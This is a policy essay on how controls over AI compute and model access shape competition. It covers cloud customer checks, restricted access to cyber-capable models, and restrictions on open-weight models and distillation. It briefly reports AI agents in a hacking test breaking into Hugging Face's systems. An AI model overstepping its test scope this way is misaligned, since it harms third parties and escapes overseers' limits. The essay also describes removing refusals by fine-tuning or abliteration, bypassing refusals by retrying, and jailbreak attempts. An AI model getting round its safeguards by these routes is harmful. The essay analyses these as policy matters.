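Egan and Heim expected a light burden, because their threshold would affect only a handful of customers and the biggest clouds have money for compliance. A smaller cloud faces a different calculation. It gains from accepting a doubtful customer only if

profit from the customer > cost of the check + (chance of a violation × penalty)

The table gives an invented example in which both clouds would earn the same profit but the large one has better screening software.

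| | Small cloud | Large cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from the customer | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of the check | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Chance that an accepted customer breaks the rules | 1% | 0.2% |
| Penalty for a violation | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected gain from accepting | −$20,000 | $78,000 |

If many small cloud providers refuse customers who are 99% likely to obey the law, honest customers with unusual owners or foreign funding have to rent from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

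Banks have done this for years, a practice known as de-risking. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office published a survey of banks near the Mexican border. An estimated 80% of them (plus or minus 11 percentage points) had limited or refused accounts for customers with a high risk of money laundering because those customers drew more attention from regulators. Rice, von Peter and Boar found in *On the Global Retreat of Correspondent Banks* (2020) that the number of banks providing payment services to foreign banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even as the value of payments grew. Banks withdrew most from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money, so part of the retreat was a response to real risk.

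Checking customers is expensive even for banks with decades of practice. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion preventing financial crime in 2022. They also note that banks largely ignored the reporting rules until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Strict penalties may be necessary to make checks work, but they also give firms more reason to refuse customers they have doubts about.

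The comparison with banks is limited because a bank has little reason to investigate a customer who earns it $50 a year, whereas a cloud company can justify spending weeks on checks for a $50 million contract. De-risking is therefore more likely to affect mid-sized customers than frontier developers. A cloud company also has more reason to investigate a doubtful customer when it has idle chips than when chips are scarce and it can replace the customer at once.

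The November rule has already had a similar effect. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that chip sellers won't supply neoclouds that rent any computing power to Chinese companies. That is stricter than the rule, which allows such rentals below its limit, and stricter than Nvidia, which had refused only customers who rented more than half their chips to Chinese firms. Nanos and colleagues report that banks have also paused loans for related data centres. A neocloud that depends on one seller and one lender can hardly keep even a small Chinese customer, although the rule allows it.

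So far these refusals have hurt Chinese developers and the neoclouds that served them. By shutting out Chinese developers, the rule may also have lowered the price of computing power for their competitors elsewhere, such as startups in California. Stan reports that rental prices for Nvidia's B300 chip fell about 7% in a month and that Asian data centres are seeking American buyers.

### Clouds that screen their rivals

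Google develops its own frontier models, and both Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI. A startup that competes with any of these developers may have to rent chips from one of the three cloud companies and, under a scheme like Egan and Heim's, tell that company who owns the startup and what the startup plans to do with the chips.

The cloud company would already know how many chips the startup rents. Through identity checks, it would also learn about the startup's investors and purpose, and it would gain a respectable reason to delay. If Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, asked one of OpenAI's rivals for more documents and took six weeks to read them, an outsider could hardly tell whether it was being careful or obstructing a competitor. Reports to the government might be even harder to challenge. American law forbids banks from telling customers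 that they have been reported for suspicious activity. If a cloud scheme copied this rule, a developer might never learn that it had been reported by a cloud company that had invested in its competitor.

This danger is inferred from the companies' incentives, not from documented cases. Cloud companies also have an incentive to treat AI developers well, because these developers are among their most valuable customers and mistreating one would scare off others. A startup refused by one cloud could also turn to Oracle or the neoclouds, but it would have fewer options if compliance costs and cautious chip sellers drove neoclouds out of the market.

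Microsoft has publicly called for know-your-customer rules. Egan and Heim treat this as useful goodwill but also recommend bringing in outside experts to guard against regulatory capture.

### What the state learns

The number of chip-hours a customer uses and how the chips are connected often suggest that the customer is training a large model, so a cloud company seldom needs to read the customer's code or data. These signs can be ambiguous, because running a popular model also takes many chips. Some clouds sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look inside a customer's work, so they have to rely on what the customer tells them about it.

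The identity records are more intrusive because they would include owners' home addresses, dates of birth and nationalities. One warning sign Egan and Heim suggest is a director or senior manager currently affiliated with a research institution in a country of concern. That could identify a front company, but it could also lead to a report on a startup whose chief scientist has a post at a Chinese university.

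Usage records can reveal a company's plans. If a startup that used 10,000 chip-hours a month orders five million, anyone who sees the order can guess that it is about to train a much larger model, perhaps months before its competitors know. Under Egan and Heim's design, the government would receive reports only on high-risk customers, and the cloud companies would keep the other records. A scheme that reported every customer above the threshold would give officials a nearly complete list of the developers who rent at that scale. Safety inspectors could use the list to find unknown developers, but an administration could also use it to pressure companies it disliked.

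American customers may have little constitutional protection against the government obtaining the records that cloud providers keep about them. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the records their banks keep about them. Congress responded two years later with a law that restricts how federal agencies obtain bank records, and cloud customers would probably need a similar law.

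## Access to the strongest models for selected users

Cloud companies check customers who want to train a model. Many more people only want to use one, and the model's developer decides what each of them may do with it. The strongest closed models run on the developer's servers, so the developer can offer one version to a power company and another to the public. Since early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have both used selective access mainly to control who can use their models' hacking skills, which are as useful to security teams as to criminals.

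### Who gets a new model first

A developer's own staff use a new model before anyone else, and the company checks the model more than the people using it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the precautions for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. A model of this kind must pass a test of whether it behaves as intended before employees can use it. OpenAI also isolates the model and monitors its actions and written reasoning. In an earlier accident at OpenAI, AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the company paused some training for two weeks, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

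Government testers look for dangerous abilities and for ways around the safeguards. When choosing partners, the developer considers how much damage an attack on them could do and how well they would protect their access. Verified professionals have to apply and prove who they are and what work they do. Members of the public need only an account, so the developer relies on software to screen their requests.

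### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. Instead, it gave the model to selected organisations under a programme described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). It named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, which it did not name.

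The partners were to use Mythos Preview for defence, mainly to find and fix weaknesses in their own software and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It promised a public report within 90 days but set no end date for the work, which it expected to continue for many months.

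In the first month, the partners together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Outsiders can't yet check the partners' total because publishing unfixed flaws would help attackers. Anthropic didn't report how many of the flaws the partners had fixed.

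The figures for open-source software are more detailed. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and paid attention to what happened after each discovery.

| Serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 |
| Real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
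| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 reports include some that maintainers asked to receive before anyone had checked them. About nine in ten of the checked findings were real, so the model was good at finding flaws. Repairs were much slower. Some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to write patches.

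On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

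### One model in two versions

A week later, Anthropic released its next model in two versions: Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests. If a request concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or seems to be part of an attempt to copy the model through distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. Mythos 5 does not have the restrictions on hacking.

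Fable 5 passed requests to an older model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the share varied widely between users. It did so for most requests about biology and chemistry, so biologists got little of the new model's ability in their own field. Anthropic accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner, and it has since reduced the false alarms in biology.

In early tests, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across many requests, and found none. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every such trick, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can notice them before anyone uses them widely.

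Anthropic says it blocks distillation out of concern that developers in authoritarian countries could copy its models and release them without safeguards. The block also makes it harder for a harmless competitor to catch up cheaply by training on Claude's answers.

Three days after the release, Anthropic suspended both models because of the June export directive, though it later restored them. In August it began offering Mythos 5 inside security products. Customers of these products might receive a suggested patch, but they can't give the model instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access.

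### Proving that you are a defender

OpenAI relied on identity checks from the start. It launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February, and in April it was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*). Members prove their identity, sign legal statements about their work and accept monitoring.

The programme, now called Daybreak Access, has two levels. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from OpenAI's general models for work such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as ways to get past a login. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the Blue version 2.0%, and the Red model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, 95.0%. Blue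 approval therefore gives a researcher who develops attacks to test defences almost no more help than the public version.

Anthropic moved closer to this approach on 6 October, when it divided its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers. All three include the latest Mythos models.

| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days |
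| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, developing exploits | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None |

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. Six months later, an individual bug hunter with a paid account could apply to use its successors. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

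The Red Team tier has stricter requirements, which established firms can meet more easily. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lets a testing firm qualify with a single credential, such as full membership of an international forum of incident-response teams. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent contract, test report or client reference. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval. The US government helps review applications for the highest tier.

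Identity checks can't show what someone will do after approval. An employee of a respectable firm could sell an attack, or a thief could take over the firm's account. For this reason, OpenAI has required individual members to use hardware security keys since September, and Anthropic caps Red Team Access at 75 users per organisation by default and keeps records of most members' use.

### The case for a head start

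The best argument for selective access is that it gives defenders time. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner called this time an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The buffer begins when people can see that a dangerous capability is coming and ends when the capability is widely available.

Toner argues that a government can't keep an AI capability away from criminals for long without increasingly invasive controls, because the capability gets cheaper after it first appears. She therefore opposes indefinite restriction but supports short delays. Better forecasts can also give defenders more time to prepare by letting them start earlier.

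How people use the time matters most. Toner's examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure and using the best models to build new security tools before attackers have those models, which is close to what Glasswing does. Others, such as stockpiling protective equipment for an epidemic, need no AI. She warns that the buffer may still be too short if AI advances very quickly or several new threats arrive at once.

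### How long the buffer lasts

Most estimates put open-weight models about half a year behind closed models in hacking skills. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* tested a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, and put the gap at six to seven months.

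The buffer for Mythos may be longer, because Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on hacking tests, according to Epoch AI. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind that trend, they will match Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after its announcement, between March and June 2027. This is a rough calculation, and one unusually good open-weight model would shorten the buffer.

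Closed competitors can catch up sooner. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. By September, five months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI had concluded that Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also restricted the most advanced uses at first.

Some critics thought the restrictions were already pointless, as Uren (2026) argued in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. But the next major Chinese release, an open-weight model called Kimi K3, did not catch up in July. Aspen Digital reports that British and American government testers found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models, so selective access still gained defenders some time.

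A six-month buffer may not be long enough to repair the flaws found during it. By convention, researchers wait 90 days before publishing a new flaw so that the maintainer can repair it, and only flaws found in the first three months of the buffer get the full 90 days. Repairs to open-source software are further behind. Anthropic expected about 3,900 of the flaws it found there to prove serious, and 75 had been patched. Even if all 75 patches had arrived in the six weeks after Glasswing began, repairing 3,900 flaws at that pace would take about six years. Anthropic expected the pace to rise, partly because many reports were recent, and AI can also write patches.

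By late October, security teams were dealing with a wave of critical vulnerabilities known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thinks this is when the risks began to materialise, but also that the strain on responders looks like a sign that the system is working. A flood of disclosures can mean that defenders are finding old flaws before criminals do, though it also means they have many left to repair.

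If repairs are the bottleneck, adding partners will help less than paying people to review and install patches. Most of Anthropic's support so far has been credits for using its models: $100 million for Glasswing and $35 million for open-source security in August. It donated $4 million in cash at the launch.

### Who benefits from being chosen

All eleven launch partners are based in the United States. Ten are large companies, and several, including Amazon and Google, have invested in Anthropic. Security could explain these choices without favoritism, because a flaw in Apple's or Microsoft's software endangers far more people than one in a startup's. But any developer that chooses partners by how many people depend on them will mostly choose incumbents.

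Selective access does little harm to competition when partners only repair their own code, but it could do much more harm when they put the model into products they sell. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI lets companies including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks do this. Mozilla's tenfold increase suggests how large an advantage the better model might give them. A startup with an older model would struggle to sell a scanner to a bank if CrowdStrike's scanner found several times as many flaws.

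Developers therefore gain influence over another industry. Security firms and other organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Axios pointed out that the arrangement also lets Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly. In June it was still unclear whether firms with access would build products that others couldn't match.

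The existence of two programmes limits this influence, because a firm that Anthropic turns down can apply to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) names partners such as SentinelOne, a competitor of CrowdStrike, and the much smaller firms Semgrep and Socket. Independent researchers also have a better chance with OpenAI, because it accepts individuals at both levels, while Anthropic limits them to its lowest tier.

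Small security firms face a further obstacle if they work for clients. Anthropic's approval covers only a firm's own systems, and each service the firm sells needs a separate application. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers instruct the model directly. This precaution is sensible because the firm's customers haven't passed any check, but it rules out some products a newcomer might want to build.

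The first named partners were all American. Foreign organisations joined later, and their access depends partly on the US government. For example, a European company that tests power grids needs a review involving the government to get the highest tier. The June directive showed that even approved foreign users can lose access overnight.

It is hard to establish how often any of these groups are refused access. Anthropic's guide to its programme gives target waiting times but no numbers of applications, approvals or refusals. Its April and June announcements name 11 of roughly 200 partners. Axios reported defenders' complaints about high refusal rates, but these were about models refusing to answer, not companies rejecting applicants. Publishing the number of approvals by country and firm size would show whether small and foreign applicants do worse, and would give attackers little help.

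Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing. If that body also chose the partners, a developer would no longer decide which of its customers' competitors had to wait for access.

### What a developer gains from its own model

A developer that withholds a model from the public can still use it for its own research. If the model makes that research s times as fast for t months, the developer gains (s − 1) × t months of progress over a competitor without an equivalent model. For example, a hypothetical 1.5-fold speed-up lasting six months would extend the developer's lead by three months, which could help it build the next model sooner.

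In one example from outside AI research, Anthropic says its protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. The whole process would speed up less. If those parts took half of the time, the project would be about 1.8 times as fast. Nine of the 14 proteins in the study yielded strong drug candidates, which Anthropic is investigating itself. When Anthropic announced this, Fable 5 was still passing most biology requests to the older model, and outside researchers were waiting for a separate access programme. Anthropic could therefore use a drug design capability that most biotech companies couldn't buy.

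The effect on competition between AI developers is probably smaller. Fable 5 gave paying customers nearly all of the new model's general coding ability from its first day, and coding is a large part of AI research. OpenAI and Google also have unreleased models, so Anthropic's gain over them is only the difference between its private model and theirs. A startup that depends on buying access is worse off, because it gets each model later than the company that built it.

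A developer that withholds a model also loses sales, and, as with an official review, the delay hurts a startup with a single product most. Voluntary restraint is therefore easiest for incumbents, who can also use the withheld model in their own laboratories.

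## Restrictions on open-weight models

Selective access gives defenders time only until somebody publishes an equally capable model with open weights. After that, Anthropic can't stop a criminal by closing their account, because they can run a copy of the weights instead. Governments have therefore considered restricting open-weight models. These models are also the main source of cheap competition for OpenAI and Anthropic, so restricting them could help incumbents a great deal even if it barely affects criminals.

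### Why ordinary safeguards fail after release

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests, ban users, fix safeguards that someone has bypassed, and withdraw the model. UK AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, because people can copy the files and run them on private machines.

The only safeguards left are those the developer trained into the model, mainly a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can remove this tendency by fine-tuning the model on examples of compliant answers. Abliteration, a quicker method, finds the internal pattern that leads to refusals and deletes it.

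Attackers may not need either method. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task in UK AISI's tests, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examined an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw).

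### What open weights do for competition

Any cloud company with enough chips can download an open-weight model and sell access to it. Competition between these companies pushes the price towards the cost of computing, which limits what a closed developer can charge for the same work. UK AISI compared what pairs of models cost to run on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. At advertised prices, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, an older Claude model cost $12.50 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A customer who knew in advance that both models would reliably solve a task would have little reason to pay Anthropic's price, although Anthropic could still charge more for harder work.

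Open weights also make customers less dependent on the developer. A hospital can run the model on its own servers without sending patient records to anyone, and the developer can't change the model or take it away. Anthropic's customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 overnight because of the June export directive. A company running GLM-5.2 on its own machines couldn't have lost its model that way.

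Other firms can build products on open-weight models without paying for a training run. The coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated Z.ai's models, according to Just Security. Researchers also depend on open-weight models, which they can inspect and modify in ways that closed developers don't allow. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

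Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution noted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A rule against Chinese models would therefore remove much of the cheap competition in the United States even if it did not restrict American open-weight developers.

### Whom each restriction reaches

**A ban on release** would stop developers from publishing the weights of certain models. It can work against criminals only if no equivalent model is available elsewhere. An American ban would apply to the startup Reflection AI, which released its first open-weight model in October, but Z.ai could still publish in China. American businesses would lose a domestic supplier, while criminals could use Z.ai's models with little loss.

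**A ban on use** would stop companies from running or hosting certain models. Banks and cloud companies would obey it, but criminals, who already break the law, would have little reason to. The ban might still inconvenience some criminals, because the largest models don't fit on an ordinary computer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill the memory of about ten Nvidia H200 chips, so many criminals would have to rent chips. They could do that abroad or use a smaller model.

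A ban on use makes more sense as protection for the user. Just Security cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. This finding is a good reason to keep the model out of weapons systems, but it has nothing to do with misuse by criminals.

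**Testing before release** hinders criminals when the results lead a developer to fix or withhold a dangerous model. It imposes costs on every developer the law covers, including those with harmless models, and developers who ignore the law can still release untested models.

**Action against distillation** targets rival developers. It can delay criminals from getting a capable open-weight model, but it does nothing about models that are already public. It also affects honest companies that train small models on the outputs of larger ones.

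**Official warnings** affect almost only lawful businesses. If the National Security Agency (NSA) advised against using Chinese models, a bank would worry about its regulator's reaction, but an extortion gang would keep using them. Warnings are also hard to challenge, because a company that loses customers over one may have no rule to contest in court.

### The marginal-risk test

It is easy to show that an open-weight model can help with a crime, but so can a search engine. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging an open model by its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds to what people can already do with closed models and older technology. Their test has six steps:

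1. Identify the threat, including who would carry out the attack and how.
2. Establish how serious the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Gather evidence of what open models add.
5. Assess how easily people can defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that the research available at the time was too thin to measure the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse.

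How dangerous a new open-weight model looks depends heavily on what it is compared with. If each model adds 10% to the danger posed by the previous one, every release looks minor, but after ten releases the danger is 2.6 times as high. Regulators should therefore compare each model with a fixed starting point as well as with the previous model.

The test is also stricter on the first developer to reach a new capability than on those who follow. If Reflection AI were the first to publish a model that could break into well-defended systems, the release would add a lot of risk. Once that model was public, an equally capable one from a competitor would add almost none. For the same reason, blocking a single model has a limited effect. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights of the stronger Kimi K3 on 27 July, so blocking GLM-5.2 would have given defenders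 less than six extra weeks.

### How far open models are behind

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similarly in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Both gaps fall within UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months, but CAISI's scores show that the gap varies a lot between skills.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best closed US model tested |
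|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive) | 39.3% | 70.5% |
| Developing exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 57.2% |

The mathematics and science tests may be too easy to show differences between the models. On the harder tests, including both hacking tests, GLM-5.2's scores ranged from about a third to three-fifths of the best closed model's.

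Kimi K3 also did much better at coding than at hacking. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), it beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (the parts of a website that users see). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The strongest models wrote an exploit that took full control for 20 of the flaws on average, while Kimi K3 did so for none. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

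In July, Chinese open-weight models were already serious competitors for ordinary coding work but still well behind as hacking tools. A ban at that point would have harmed customers considerably and prevented relatively little misuse. The balance could change within months, and Kimi K3 already posed some risk. In one of ten attempts, it completed the whole simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended businesses on its own once someone gave it access to the network.

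### What open models add to real attacks

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, writes that criminals and state-backed groups now use software that was designed for authorised test attacks and directs an AI model to search a target's systems for weaknesses. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to this software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to AI companies' models.

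The NCSC's findings cover most of the steps in the marginal-risk test. The danger already existed, since none of the weaknesses was new and the tools did nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already do. Standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. AI added speed, persistence and thoroughness at a low price. The attacks were easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that this could change.

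Open-weight models account for only part of that increase. Attackers who lost them could turn to the illegal resellers, and the NCSC didn't say how many used each. Price would still matter to them. At advertised rates, one attempt at the simulated network attack cost UK AISI about $85 with Claude Opus and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could make about 11 attempts with Claude Opus or 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far each time.

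The evidence on biological weapons is much weaker. GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than American models did, and in more detail. But CAISI measured whether the model answered, not whether the answers were correct, so a model that gave confident but false answers would look dangerous. CAISI also did not test a version with the refusals removed.

OpenAI had tried a better method in 2025, before it released its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, an existing closed OpenAI model, and they concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available from open-weight models. This comes close to measuring marginal risk directly, but newer models have since overtaken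 gpt-oss.

### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials were reviving plans to keep Chinese models out of American companies. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Other officials had discussed an NSA warning and an order that would have let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Opponents of regulation inside the administration had stopped all these plans, but some of those opponents had since left.

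An Axios source said that leading AI companies or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models every three to five months. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told reporters he had not discussed a ban on Chinese open models with the administration, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

Dean Ball, who co-authored the proposal to regulate companies by their spending and was now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had meanwhile started an argument about official warnings. He wrote on X that open-weight models were ultimately "ungovernable" and deterred investment in AI. According to The AI Daily Brief, he also guessed that the administration would eventually realise it didn't need a ban, because agencies could create enough doubt about Chinese models to make regulated firms drop them.

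Shopifreaks' *OpenAI strategy lead pushes for regulatory pressure on Chinese open-weight models* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch article, instead describes this as a recommendation that Ball retracted after the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the investor Martin Casado objected. The difference matters for judging Ball, but in both versions the warnings would have the effect of a ban without anyone having to pass one.

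David Sacks took the opposite side, writing on 19 July that the leading closed labs were "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue", wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition, and had "laid their cards on the table". Ball's post is weak evidence for such a broad claim, since he was one employee and OpenAI soon took a different position in public. But the mechanism Ball described was realistic. One of Axios' sources said procurement rules, blacklist threats and public pressure were already pushing companies away from Chinese models.

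Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) answered Ball's point about investment by arguing that customers who switch to a cheaper model have decided the best one isn't worth the extra money, which is ordinary competition. The article found it more plausible to make a trade complaint that China might be backing products sold below cost to damage an American industry. That would be an argument about unfair pricing, not misuse.

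Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted on 24 July, opposed restrictions on open-weight models. The signatories accepted that developers lose control of weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to help startups and researchers get computing power.

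The signatories had commercial interests too. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* observed that none of the first 25 companies sold access to a closed frontier model, and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open one. Google and OpenAI initially stayed out but joined over the following weekend. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Signing committed OpenAI to little, because it could support openness in general and still consider a particular restriction timely.

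Anthropic didn't sign. In a statement on 27 July, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Such a restriction would protect American AI companies from competition, which he said had never been his goal.

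Amodei asked for three other measures: tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models, and he thought it did not matter whether that government published the weights.

His argument against a ban on use is sound, and it runs against Anthropic's commercial interest. But all three of his measures would also make it harder for Chinese developers to compete with Anthropic. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) considered the position a ban in disguise.

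### What the government did

The administration didn't impose a ban. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, it turned to making American models more competitive, according to a New York Times report summarised by The Decoder. The voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which the White House completed in August but did not plan to publish, states that it should not be read as restricting open models after release. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List over distillation.

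Congress was considering narrower limits on use. A House bill introduced on 1 October would bar federal agencies from using models made by "foreign entities of concern" and from buying software that relies on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would prohibit the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese companies, or models substantially derived from them. Under that bill, an American startup that built its product on Kimi K3 would have to rebuild it before selling to the military. The two bills address spying and unreliable code but would not stop a criminal from downloading the same model.

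### The campaign against distillation

The White House took a harder line on distillation. In April it promised to act against foreign companies that exploit American models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). In July officials accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, distinguished legitimate distillation, which produces smaller and cheaper models, from "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over the covert kind.

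Masnick doubted the accusation because Fable 5 came out only five weeks before Kimi K3 and was offline for part of that period. He also rejected the word "theft" because AI companies had trained their own models on other people's writing and Anthropic had paid a large settlement over pirated books. Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had used OpenAI's outputs.

AI companies acted before the government did. In October, according to Zhou, Anthropic stopped users from editing the record of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning. It also installed a system to detect bulk copying, cut the quotas of suspected accounts and banned tens of thousands of them. Anthropic reported that these steps reduced the amount of extractable reasoning text by 90 to 99%, with a false alarm rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to accounts, Anthropic would wrongly flag fewer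 than 1,000 of every million honest accounts.

The safeguards seem to have had some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai did not release a new flagship model in November as planned. One unnamed source blamed part of the delay on better protection against distillation. But Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month, and said a new design let it match models about three or four times its size.

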